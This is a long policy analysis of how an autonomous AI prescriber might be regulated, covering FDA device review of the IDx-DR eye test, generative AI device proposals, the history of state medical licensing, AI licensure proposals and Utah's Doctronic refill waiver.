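In a 510(k), the new device is compared with an earlier one, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. In 2022 the FDA cleared a later version of the eye test described below. In its clearance letter, which appears in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the FDA found the device equivalent only "for the indications for use stated in the enclosure".

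According to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*, a De Novo decision also opens a new regulatory class, and later devices of the same type can enter by 510(k) with the first one as their predicate. Tern, the hypothetical blood-pressure prescriber, would have no obvious predicate, so it would need a De Novo decision or, if the FDA judged the risk high, premarket approval. If Tern went through De Novo, its competitors could then seek clearance by comparison with it, so the conditions the FDA set for Tern would shape the federal test for later AI prescribers.

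### An eye test that works without a specialist

LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorized. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph each eye twice and upload the images. The software checks their quality and, without a specialist reading them first, gives the doctor one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or screen again in a year.

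The evidence came from a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and three expert readers at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's results. IDx, the company Abràmoff founded, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept the results from the company until it ended.

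Of the 819 participants with usable results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software caught 173 of them and correctly passed 556 of the 621 others. After the planned statistical adjustments, sensitivity (the share of people with the disease the test catches) was 87.2%, and specificity (the share of people without it the test passes) was 90.7%. Earlier studies using the same grading scale had measured ophthalmologists' sensitivity at 33%, 34% and 73%.

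The formal test required the software to exceed 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity, and it clearly did. Abràmoff and colleagues also report that it beat higher targets of 85% and 82.5%. The whole confidence interval for specificity lies above the higher target, but the interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so true sensitivity could be below 85%. If every patient the reading centre failed to grade had counted against the software, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

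The chance that a positive result is correct also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. About a quarter of the trial's participants had the disease, partly because the researchers recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes, and 73% of positive results were correct. In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, a test with the same accuracy would produce 87 correct referrals, 84 unnecessary referrals and 13 missed cases per 1,000 patients.

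### What the authorization left open

The trial showed that novices using one camera model could detect one disease about as accurately as the company had promised. It did not follow patients to see whether they kept more of their sight. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff, 2025) cites randomized trials that found better patient outcomes when the system was used, but the FDA did not require that evidence in 2018. The trial also did not validate the software for other eye diseases. The software passed six people whose optic nerves had a feature associated with glaucoma, and its label tells doctors not to rely on it for anything except retinopathy.

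In its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA explains why it accepted a test that misses about one in eight cases. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a repeat screening gives another chance to catch a missed case, and some patients will see an eye specialist anyway. A false alarm leads only to an eye examination that the patient should have every year.

That reasoning would not apply to Tern, because Tern selects treatment, while LumineticsCore identifies patients who should see a doctor. When Tern makes a mistake, the patient may already be taking the wrong drug, and the mistake might go unnoticed until the patient falls, has a kidney test or goes to an emergency department. The FDA would therefore presumably want stronger evidence for Tern.

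The FDA advised on the design of the eye trial but did not run it. A state that relied on the maker's evidence would probably see the same 819 results, but it could also look at what happens after the test, such as whether clinics make referrals and patients keep their appointments.

### Which changes need a new review

The 2018 decision also required the company to write a protocol specifying which software changes would need a new 510(k), namely those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2021 the FDA cleared a modified version without a new trial because, according to Innolitics, the company stated that its modifications did not affect clinical performance. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study the company ran at eight primary care sites in 2023 for a version using a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one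 picture of each eye instead of two.

In 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to approve future changes to a device in advance. A maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, listing the changes it intends to make, the tests each must pass and the risks each might create. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without another submission. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

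Such a plan would suit Tern if the company wanted to retrain its software on more cuff readings and check each version against the same test cases. It would work poorly for replacing the underlying language model with another company's new release, since Tern could hardly predict how the new model would question patients. If the FDA approved a year of updates at once under such a plan but the state reviewed each one separately, state review would cause nearly all the delay.

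### Software that never reaches the FDA

Some medical software is not a device in law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes clinical decision support, software that helps clinicians decide about care, if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment;
- it displays or analyses medical information;
- it gives its recommendations to a health care professional;
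- it lets that professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional need not rely mainly on the software.

An autonomous prescriber fails the last two conditions, because no professional receives the recommendation or checks it.

There has been disagreement over how strictly to read these conditions. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, argues in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025) that guidance from September 2022 narrowed the exclusion too far. The guidance treated software as a device if clinicians might defer to it, had little time to question it, or could not follow how it combined several kinds of data. He warned that almost any AI tool inside an electronic medical record could then need review, and that developers would leave out useful features to avoid it.

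In January 2026 the FDA replaced that guidance with a looser version. The 2022 text had generally treated software that gave a doctor a single recommendation as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This helps tools that advise doctors but not Tern. Gottlieb's proposal has the same limit. It would spare tools that inform clinicians but not those that make autonomous diagnoses or treatment decisions.

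The exclusion gives companies a reason to keep a doctor nominally in charge. If a doctor approves each of Tern's suggestions with a click, the company may avoid device review, even if the doctor rarely disagrees. Such a product would not need H.R. 238, because the doctor is the prescriber. It also could not meet the bill's federal condition, because the FDA does not approve, clear or authorize software that it does not treat as a device.

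### Why a language model is harder to test

LumineticsCore suits device review because the whole task can be written down. The input is four photographs from a specified camera, the output is one of two results, and expert readers can determine the right answer. The software also gave consistent results in a separate study, in which staff put 24 people through the full procedure ten times each and 23 got the same result every time.

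A general-purpose language model has none of these properties. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) lists the difficulties: users can ask anything, one system performs many tasks, and similar questions can produce different answers. A patient might tell Tern about dizziness, a new herbal supplement and a plan to become pregnant in one message. No test set can cover every conversation, and doctors may disagree about the right prescription in many of them. A reviewer can measure how often Tern agrees with a panel of doctors, but that is weaker evidence than accuracy on graded photographs of retinas.

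Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff showed how much work it takes to make a general model testable. They gave four commercial models, all since superseded, the same task as LumineticsCore, using a public set of retinal images. They first had to settle on the prompts, the image format and the form of the answer. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against an estimated 0.94 for retina specialists. Depending on the wording of the prompt, its sensitivity ranged from 54% to 63% and its specificity from 91% to 75%. The prompt had become part of the device, since changing a paragraph of instructions could change the error rate as much as a new algorithm would. Newer models would probably score higher, but a maker would still have to settle on a prompt before anyone could measure them.

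The FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026, and Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* describes its two main ideas. The first is to base the amount of evidence required on how clinically significant the device's output is and how independently the device acts. Tern would score high on both. The second is a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on physician training, in which a device would pass benchmark tests and then have its performance confirmed in clinical use. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

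Monitoring is harder when a company builds on another company's model, as many do, because it may not know how the model works or when it changes. The FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential technical information for the agency to consult when it reviews a device. Drug regulators use a similar system for ingredients such as capsules, whose makers do not want to reveal the recipe to the drug company. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

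The competency idea would make federal review more like the way states judge doctors, so a state's review would be more likely to duplicate the FDA's. None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper, some of them about AI agents. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that hundreds of comments had arrived by November, but the policy had not.

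### The record on generative AI

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices held 1,614 authorizations as of 4 September 2026, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from an app company. The count is imperfect. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) examined 119 software-heavy devices that the FDA had cleared over five months and found 15 whose makers advertised AI features that appeared neither in the clearance summary nor on the list.

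None of the authorized devices appears to be generative. In July 2026 the FDA said it had not authorized any AI chatbots. After the discussion paper came out, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorized any generative device.

The nearest thing since then is a chest X-ray tool from DeepHealth, which received 510(k) clearance in September. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes it as built on a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. The clearance covers only detecting and locating suspected abnormalities. A company can evidently get a general model through device review if it restricts the output to what reviewers know how to check.

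Tools that write their own text are closer to the market than they were. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, describes software that would draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the designation for another report-drafting product in November. Breakthrough designation gives a company earlier and closer contact with reviewers but does not allow it to sell the product.

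The FDA has also allowed some generative tools to be used without reviewing them first. Its TEMPO pilot exempts selected digital health devices from certain premarket requirements while their makers collect data on real patients. Reuter (2026) reports in *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* that the first participant was Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors. Another, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent on the phone. An AI prescriber in such a pilot could operate with the FDA's knowledge and still fail clause (B) of H.R. 238, because the clause does not list an exemption from review among its permissions.

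### What recalls show about review

If review worked well, few authorized devices would later turn out to be dangerous. Recalls are the usual measure of this, though a rough one. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered serious enough to threaten health or life. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through 510(k), 21 (19%) had premarket approval and eight (7%) were exempt from review.

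Critics of 510(k) have relied on these figures ever since. Most of the devices in the worst recalls had reached the market through comparison with an older product, a route that does not generally require a clinical trial. But because the FDA clears far more devices than it approves, the figures do not show that a 510(k) device is more likely to be recalled than one with premarket approval.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled, accounting for 182 recall events. The most common cause was wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and Lee and colleagues linked the pattern to a lack of clinical validation before sale.

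The 6% recall rate can't stand in for the false approval rate in the probability model above, because some recalls are minor software corrections and some unsafe devices are never recalled because their faults go unnoticed. Most devices in the sample also assist a clinician who can catch mistakes. A fully autonomous system has no clinician to catch its mistakes or report its faults. Some faults might therefore go unreported, and its recall record could look better than that of an equally flawed assistive tool.

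The early recalls matter most for choosing between review and monitoring. Faults that appear within months suggest that testing on ordinary patients before sale would have caught some of them. They also suggest that a state monitoring the first year of use could find problems missing from the FDA's file, if clinics and pharmacies report them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are "still looser than they should be".

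### The cost of asking for evidence

Defenders of lighter review reply that patients also suffer when useful tools, such as the eye test, arrive late. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend, and retinopathy blinds more than 24,000 Americans each year, according to Abràmoff and colleagues. A test that catches 87% of cases in an ordinary clinic is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise have no test. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay access to good tools and discourage investment. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that many of these companies are keeping to administrative products until the FDA clarifies its requirements, because "no one really wants to be the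 guinea pig".

The history of LumineticsCore suggests that the FDA's review time was a small part of the burden. The company applied on 12 January 2018 and received a decision 89 days later. The trial before that had taken about six months, and Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff say such studies often cost tens of millions of dollars. A faster review would not remove that cost. Only a lower standard of evidence would, or a plan like TEMPO's that lets companies gather part of the evidence after launch.

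Later entrants also had to pay for clinical testing, because the 2018 decision requires clinical performance data for every device in the new class, including those submitted through a 510(k). The FDA received the application for a competing device, AEYE-DS, in April 2022 and cleared it that November, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients. A 510(k) can therefore require as much evidence as the original review if the decision that created the class required it.

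Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff estimate that even the most widely used cleared medical AI devices reach fewer than 1% of the patients who could benefit. They attribute this partly to regulatory complexity and uncertainty, and suggest that state medical boards could license general-purpose models for specific tasks instead. Companies would still have to prove accuracy on each task, so the proposal would change who examines the evidence more than how much evidence companies must produce.

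## What state medical licensing achieved and what a licence for AI would test

Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff suggested that state medical boards license general-purpose models, borrowing from a system that the states built for doctors over about a century. Economists have measured some of that system's effects on patients, and their results give a rough idea of what a state licence could add to FDA review of an AI.

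### How states came to license doctors

For much of the nineteenth century, almost anyone in the United States could set up as a doctor. *Specialization and Regulation* (Law and Kim, 2004) reports that colonial and early state laws regulated medicine but generally did not stop unlicensed people from practising. This mattered less in small towns, where patients knew the few local doctors by reputation. Law and Kim argue that patients could no longer rely on reputation as they moved to cities and bought care from strangers.

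In 1877 Illinois passed a law that became a model for other states. It required anyone practising medicine to hold a licence and allowed a new State Board of Health to examine people who had not graduated from a recognized school. A year later the board estimated that the law had driven at least 1,400 non-graduates out of the state (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, 2020). By 1900 all 48 states and territories in Law and Kim's table had a licensing law for doctors.

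The Supreme Court upheld such laws in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). West Virginia required doctors to have a degree from a college its board of health considered reputable, to have practised in the state for ten years, or to pass the board's examination. Frank Dent had a few years' practice and a diploma from a college of "eclectic" medicine, a movement that favoured herbal remedies. The board rejected the diploma, and a court fined Dent $50 for practising without a certificate. The justices unanimously upheld his conviction, reasoning that a state may demand qualifications that relate to the work and that people can reach by reasonable study. A state could therefore bar a doctor from practising without proving that the doctor had harmed anyone, and it relies on the same power when it refuses to let an AI prescribe.

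When a licensing law accepts diplomas, its strictness depends on the schools that issue them. The AMA began inspecting medical schools in 1906. In 1910 the educator Abraham Flexner published a survey for the Carnegie Foundation that recommended closing all but 28 schools, according to Schmick's *The Effect of Flexner-Era Medical School Closures on Physician Geographic Distribution* (2022). Closures and mergers cut the number of schools by 40% between 1905 and 1915, a decline that had begun before Flexner wrote. Nearly all state boards could refuse graduates of schools they considered inferior, which gave the private gradings legal force.

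The examinations converged more slowly. The National Board of Medical Examiners, a private body founded in 1915, offered a test that states could accept in place of their own, and states accepted it one by one. Since the 1990s every state has relied on the same three-step United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) for doctors with an MD. States still differ on details such as how many attempts they allow and how much hospital training they require.

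### One national test and fifty boards

Each state decides whether to license a doctor, and no federal agency has to approve. Non-governmental national bodies accredit the medical schools and write the licensing examination, the USMLE. Idaho's board, for example, checks an applicant's record and handles complaints about practising doctors. It does not test whether the applicant can read an electrocardiogram, because the applicant's teachers and the USMLE have already done that.

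The boards differ widely in how they discipline doctors. Harris and Byhoff (2017) compared the boards' disciplinary records from 2010 to 2014 and found that the yearly rate of actions per doctor was about four times as high in the strictest state as in the most lenient. Much of this gap probably comes from the boards' budgets, legal powers and habits, since the quality of doctors is unlikely to vary fourfold between states when they have all passed the same examination. But some states may have more bad doctors or patients readier to complain, so the gap does not prove that any one board is too lenient. Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank, which collects disciplinary actions, partly because disciplined doctors had been moving to other states.

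An AI would make differences in discipline between states easier to see. If Tern ran the same software in Idaho and Ohio and only Ohio disciplined its maker, nobody could attribute the difference to the prescriber.

### Did licensing improve care?

Economists have long suspected that professions seek licensing to keep competitors out. Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets made the classic case in 1945, when they found that doctors earned more than dentists even after allowing for doctors' longer training. The other explanation is that patients cannot judge a doctor's skill, so a licence that removes the worst practitioners makes the market work better. Both explanations predict fewer doctors and higher fees, but only the second predicts higher quality.

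Law and Kim studied the effects of state medical licensing from 1880 to 1930. They scored each state from 0 to 7 by how many requirements it imposed on doctors, including an examination, a four-year medical degree, two years of college beforehand and an internship, and compared the scores with outcomes in the same state over time. Stricter states ended up with fewer doctors per head. Most of the restriction came from the four-year degree and the college requirement, while the earliest measures, a basic law and a board, were associated with more doctors.

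Law and Kim found that stricter licensing had no significant effect on deaths overall or on deaths from cancer and diabetes. It was associated with fewer deaths among infants, among mothers and from appendicitis, where a competent doctor of the period could make a difference. They also found no effect on doctors' incomes, using the same income data as Friedman and Kuznets. But by 1929, when those data begin, states differed in only three requirements, so the comparison shows at most that the last few additions did not raise pay.

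The results on deaths are based on few observations. Anderson and colleagues point out that Law and Kim had data on maternal deaths for only two years, 1920 and 1930, and could not rule out that something else had changed in the stricter states.

Anderson and colleagues' own study of midwives is much stronger. In the early twentieth century most American women gave birth at home with a single attendant, so a death in childbirth could be linked to one kind of practitioner, which is rarely possible with modern hospital care. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen cities began to require midwives to hold a licence. The study compared yearly maternal deaths before and after each state law with those in states that had not changed their rules. It adjusted for factors such as income from federal maternity programmes, the number of doctors, and the quality of milk and water.

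Licensing midwives cut maternal deaths by 7% to 8%, from an average of about 648 per 100,000 births. Midwives attended perhaps 40% of births before the First World War, so the fall among their patients may have been about 18%. Deaths from blood poisoning and tetanus unrelated to childbirth did not fall similarly, so better general hygiene probably does not explain the result. City-level data gave a similar estimate of 6.7% after accounting for separate trends in each city. Infant deaths fell more modestly overall, but by 9.6% among non-white babies, whose mothers relied most on midwives.

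These licences varied widely between states. Mississippi judged applicants on character, cleanliness and intelligence, while California, Washington and Wisconsin required a diploma and an examination. Several states barred midwives from using forceps or giving drugs, and New Jersey and Washington required them to call a doctor if labour became abnormal. An AI licence could similarly limit what its holder may attempt. For example, Tern might have to hand over any pregnant patient.

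Recent work on the Flexner years supports the finding that fewer practitioners can mean better care. Clay, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era*, estimate that the closure of medical schools within 300 miles left an area with 4% fewer doctors per head, but that infant mortality fell by 8% and other mortality by 4%. The doctors those schools would have trained would apparently have done more harm than good.

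Later tightening of licensing rules has produced much less benefit. Anderson and colleagues review a study by Kleiner and Kudrle, which found that US Air Force recruits who grew up in the states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than other recruits, although basic dental work cost more in those states. One of the studies they cite about limits on nurses found that barring nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled drugs had no effect on infant deaths and raised the price of routine child visits. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, concedes in its *Appendix C* that the midwife laws improved quality, but it also lists a study in which stricter rules for accountants had no effect.

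Strict rules can also keep good doctors out. In the United States, most doctors who trained abroad must repeat their hospital training before they can practise. Chen (2025) found that immigrant emergency doctors gave better care than their American-trained colleagues, even within the same hospital. In Chile, where many foreign doctors arrived in a short time, Atal, Larroucau and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' Occupational Licensing and the Quantity-Quality Trade-Off*, found that hospital patients did better when there were more doctors and worse when the doctors had lower scores on the licensing examination. Both findings matter for AI. Among human doctors, the score helps predict the care patients will get, and a pass mark set too high causes deaths by leaving patients without a doctor.

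States can lower that cost by accepting each other's licences, which is called reciprocity. The Cato Institute published an analysis of seven states, including Idaho, that began recognizing doctors' licences from any other state between 2018 and 2023. In those states, the share of residents with a personal doctor rose.

Professions also shape licensing rules. In *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) traced licensing laws for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. States licensed dangerous work earlier and more often, as the public-interest explanation predicts. But across nine major occupations, the chance that a state regulated an occupation also rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of a professional association being founded there, and states regulated occupations sooner when immigrants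 arrived to compete in them. States seldom repealed licensing laws. Doctors' associations will have a say in any state licence for AI and have an interest in making it hard to get. This is presumably why the Cicero Institute included a finding against protecting human incumbents in its model act.

The midwife laws brought rules to a trade that had none. Anderson and colleagues warn that adding a requirement to an already regulated market might have a quite different effect. Under H.R. 238 the FDA would already have reviewed Tern, so adding a state examination would be closer to the stricter rules for dentists than to the first rules for midwives.

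### Two proposals to license AI

Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra argued for licensing AI in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, published in November 2025. They started from the Healthy Technology Act and thought independent practice might "still be a stretch", but wanted better oversight of the language models that doctors already use. They argued that device review fits broad, changing models poorly and assumes that one manufacturer controls the product, whereas a clinical model may combine one company's foundation model with another's fine-tuning and a third's plug-ins.

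The proposed licence for AI is modelled on a doctor's career. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) proposes that a developer apply for a core licence for the base model and list the competencies it claims the model has. The model would have to reach minimum scores on each and then spend a period in supervised practice, which the paper calls an AI residency. The licence would specify the tasks the model may do, the patients it may treat and how much autonomy it has. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health-economics institute, describes what would happen after licensing. The developer would rerun updated tests every year and report results from real patients. A board would hear complaints and could put a model on probation, order a fix, or suspend or revoke the licence. A public database would list disciplined models. Hospitals would decide which licensed tasks to allow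 on their own wards, as they now do for surgeons.

Bressman and colleagues would prefer a new federal board to run all this. They also describe a version that uses existing bodies. The FDA would do the assessment before launch, so that developers need not apply to fifty states, and state medical boards would then take over supervision and discipline. This version would divide the work much as medical licensing does for doctors, with a federal agency in place of the private examiners.

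Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel took up the idea for autonomous systems in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (April 2026). Bergman explained the process in an interview with Penn LDI, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI must first score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the USMLE and on any relevant specialist examination. It then works in the clinic under supervision, with clinicians reviewing a set number of its cases. If it does well enough, it gets a licence for a defined scope in that setting, and the licence must be renewed every year or two. In Bergman's example, the licensed AI takes histories and recommends next steps but does not prescribe without a clinician.

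A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, would issue the certificates and charge developers fees to fund its work. Congress would have to create the office by statute, because federal certification would bind the states and an executive order cannot override state law.

| | Human doctors | Bressman and colleagues, using existing bodies | Bergman and colleagues | H.R. 238 |
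|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests ability | National examiners and accredited hospitals | The FDA, then accredited health systems | New federal office | The FDA |
| Who sets the scope | State law | The licence, which hospitals may narrow | Federal licence, plus state rules | State statute, drug by drug |
| Who disciplines | State board | State boards, with a federal coordinator | The federal office at renewal, states under their own rules | Not specified |
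| Can a state refuse? | Yes | Not settled | Not on grounds of competence | Yes |

The last row matters most for dual approval, and Bergman's answer is not entirely clear. He advises states to regulate scope of practice, supervision and enforcement rather than certify competence themselves, and he describes the federal standard as a minimum to which states can add their own rules. If scope remains a state matter, Idaho could decide that no AI may prescribe there, and the federal certificate would have no effect in Idaho. If the certificate obliges Idaho to admit a certified prescriber, the state has lost its veto and the arrangement is federal-only approval with state supervision. Developers want something like the second arrangement. GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* describes AI health companies lobbying for a single federal route because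 they say state-by-state approval slows them down.

### What an examination would show

The examination is the weakest part of both proposals, because current models pass it. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a systematic review of 39 benchmarks from December 2025, reports that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96% on a set of USMLE questions. That model is from 2024, and its successors are far more capable. If every serious applicant scores above the human median, the examination rejects none of them, and its false approval rate in the error model is close to 100%.

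Few human candidates fail the licensing examination either. Law and Kim cite figures showing that about 96% of candidates passed between 1926 and 1941, when medical schools were admitting only about 60% of applicants. The schools had already rejected the people they expected to fail, and teachers then watched the rest treat patients for years. A pass was informative to a state board because the candidate had been through this selection and supervision, and an AI that passes the examination has not.

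A high test score is also weaker evidence of an AI's other abilities than of a doctor's. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, says in Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), a repost of a Medscape article, that these systems reason nothing like a person and need tests written for them. He uses the term "fragile frontier" for the problem that a model may do superbly on one test and terribly on another that looks similar. A doctor who can recite the interactions of every blood-pressure drug will almost certainly question a home reading of 60/40 from a patient who feels fine. Tern might know the interactions just as well but adjust the dose without questioning the reading.

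There is less evidence from clinics than from examinations. The benchmark review cites an earlier search that found only four peer-reviewed studies of language models in actual clinical use. Bergman responds that recent trials show these systems doing well at much of the thinking in primary care, and that his proposal adds a supervised period after the examination. Most of the screening would therefore have to happen during that period.

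How well a supervised trial screens for faults depends on the number of cases. Suppose Tern makes a dangerous prescribing error once in 1,000 patients. The chance that 500 supervised cases contain no such error is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so a 500-case trial would usually miss the fault. Reviewers would need about 3,000 cases to bring that chance down to 5%. A clinic that sees 20 patients a day would need 150 working days to see that many. Bergman's rural clinic has few or no doctors left to review them, which is why it wants the AI.

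Doctors elsewhere could review the cases remotely, or the AI could serve its residency in one of the accredited centres that Bressman and colleagues propose, though the results would then come from other patients. Bergman himself warns that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results locally, as hospitals learned from the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool they bought to spot dangerous infections. A state licence could help if the state required a smaller check on its own patients after a long trial elsewhere.

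Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports Emanuel's different concern about supervision, that a human in the loop may make results worse as AI becomes more accurate. If so, some of the disagreements a reviewer counts against Tern will be the reviewer's mistakes, and the licensing body will need to check what happened to the patients to find out whether Tern or the reviewer was right.

### Who would discipline the software

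Bressman wants a licence mainly for oversight after launch, which he told Medscape is "not the strength of the FDA". State boards supervise doctors for their whole careers, so in theory they are better placed to do this.

In an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called the proposal a "clever thought experiment" and doubted that boards would have the expertise. They thought some central regulation would still be needed to find a model's particular dangers before anyone used it. The boards' record is another reason for doubt. They act mainly on complaints, and a patient whose dose is slightly too high for a year may never know there is anything to complain about. Boards already differ fourfold in how often they discipline doctors, whose work they understand, and they will probably differ at least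 as much over software. Where a state gives the job to another office, the board may object, as Utah's did over that state's prescribing programme.

A better licensing system for software might rely less on complaints. The annual retests and reports of clinical results that Bressman and colleagues propose would reach a board even if nobody had noticed a problem. Pharmacies could add data on early refills and cancelled prescriptions. Small states could share the work of analysing the data while still making their own decisions, much as they did when they stopped writing their own examinations.

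A board's sanctions also depend on the licence holder having something to lose. A doctor who faces suspension could lose income and reputation, and has to explain the decision to colleagues. Nica, Istrate and Povoa (2026), in *Passing is not entrusting*, make this point about intensive care, where a model can pass the examination but nobody can hold it accountable for a decision. Bressman and colleagues instead assign liability to the clinician and the hospital while a clinician supervises the model or it does higher-risk work, and to the developer once the model acts on its own in lower-risk work.

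That rule leaves a gap for Tern, which would act alone in work that is not always low-risk. It also leaves much for the courts to settle. McCoy expects safeguards for medical AI to accumulate piecemeal, partly through malpractice suits. Law and Kim's history suggests that a licence could make such suits easier to win. They found that malpractice cases in state appeal courts became more common after states introduced licensing examinations and four-year degrees, even though doctors had probably improved. They attribute the increase to licensing, which defined the standard of care a doctor had to meet and so made a failure to meet it easier to prove. A patient harmed by Tern would have a stronger case if Tern's licence specified which patients it should have referred.

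Suspension would work differently too. When a board suspends a doctor, a few thousand patients have to find another one. Suspending Tern would leave all its patients in the state without a prescriber on the same day, so a board might hesitate even with good evidence. Probation and compulsory fixes are easier to use. Because the company would probably run one model everywhere, a fix that Ohio's board required could also reach patients in Idaho, unless the company found it cheaper to leave Ohio.

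## AI prescribing in Utah and the gap between regulators

Utah's first AI system for renewing prescriptions operates under a temporary waiver from the state's AI office, without a state licence or federal clearance. The medical licensing board learned of the programme only after launch and asked the state to suspend it. The state refused, and the FDA did not intervene.

### A waiver from the AI office

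The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of Utah's Department of Commerce, runs the regulatory sandbox that the state set up in 2024. It uses each waiver to watch an AI product in use and decide whether the rules should change. The agency that regulates the activity must also sign the waiver. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which the medical board advises.

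Doctronic runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service with doctors in all 50 states. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out its terms with Utah. Despite the title, all three parties signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. For twelve months, the division would take no action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorized a renewal. Doctors would also not face discipline for having their names on the AI's renewals without any contact with the patient. Other law stayed in force, including the patient's right to sue. Doctronic had to obtain any federal permits it needed and show them to the office on request, but it did not have to produce any before launch.

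A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the label on the pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records. It then asks whether the drug is working, what side effects the patient has noticed, what else they take and whether their health has changed. If nothing looks wrong, it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's note, gives the charge as $4. The AI can't start a drug or change a dose, and it must hand the case to a Utah-licensed physician if the records conflict or the case is too complex. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

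At launch the system could renew 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. The list excluded narcotics, stimulants, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. Most of the drugs were common long-term treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but the list also included blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

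Physician review would loosen in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician would check each renewal before the pharmacy received it. For the next 1,000, a physician would check each renewal afterwards. After that, physicians would review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic had to report monthly on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed with it, and any complaints or harm the company learned of. The office could end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

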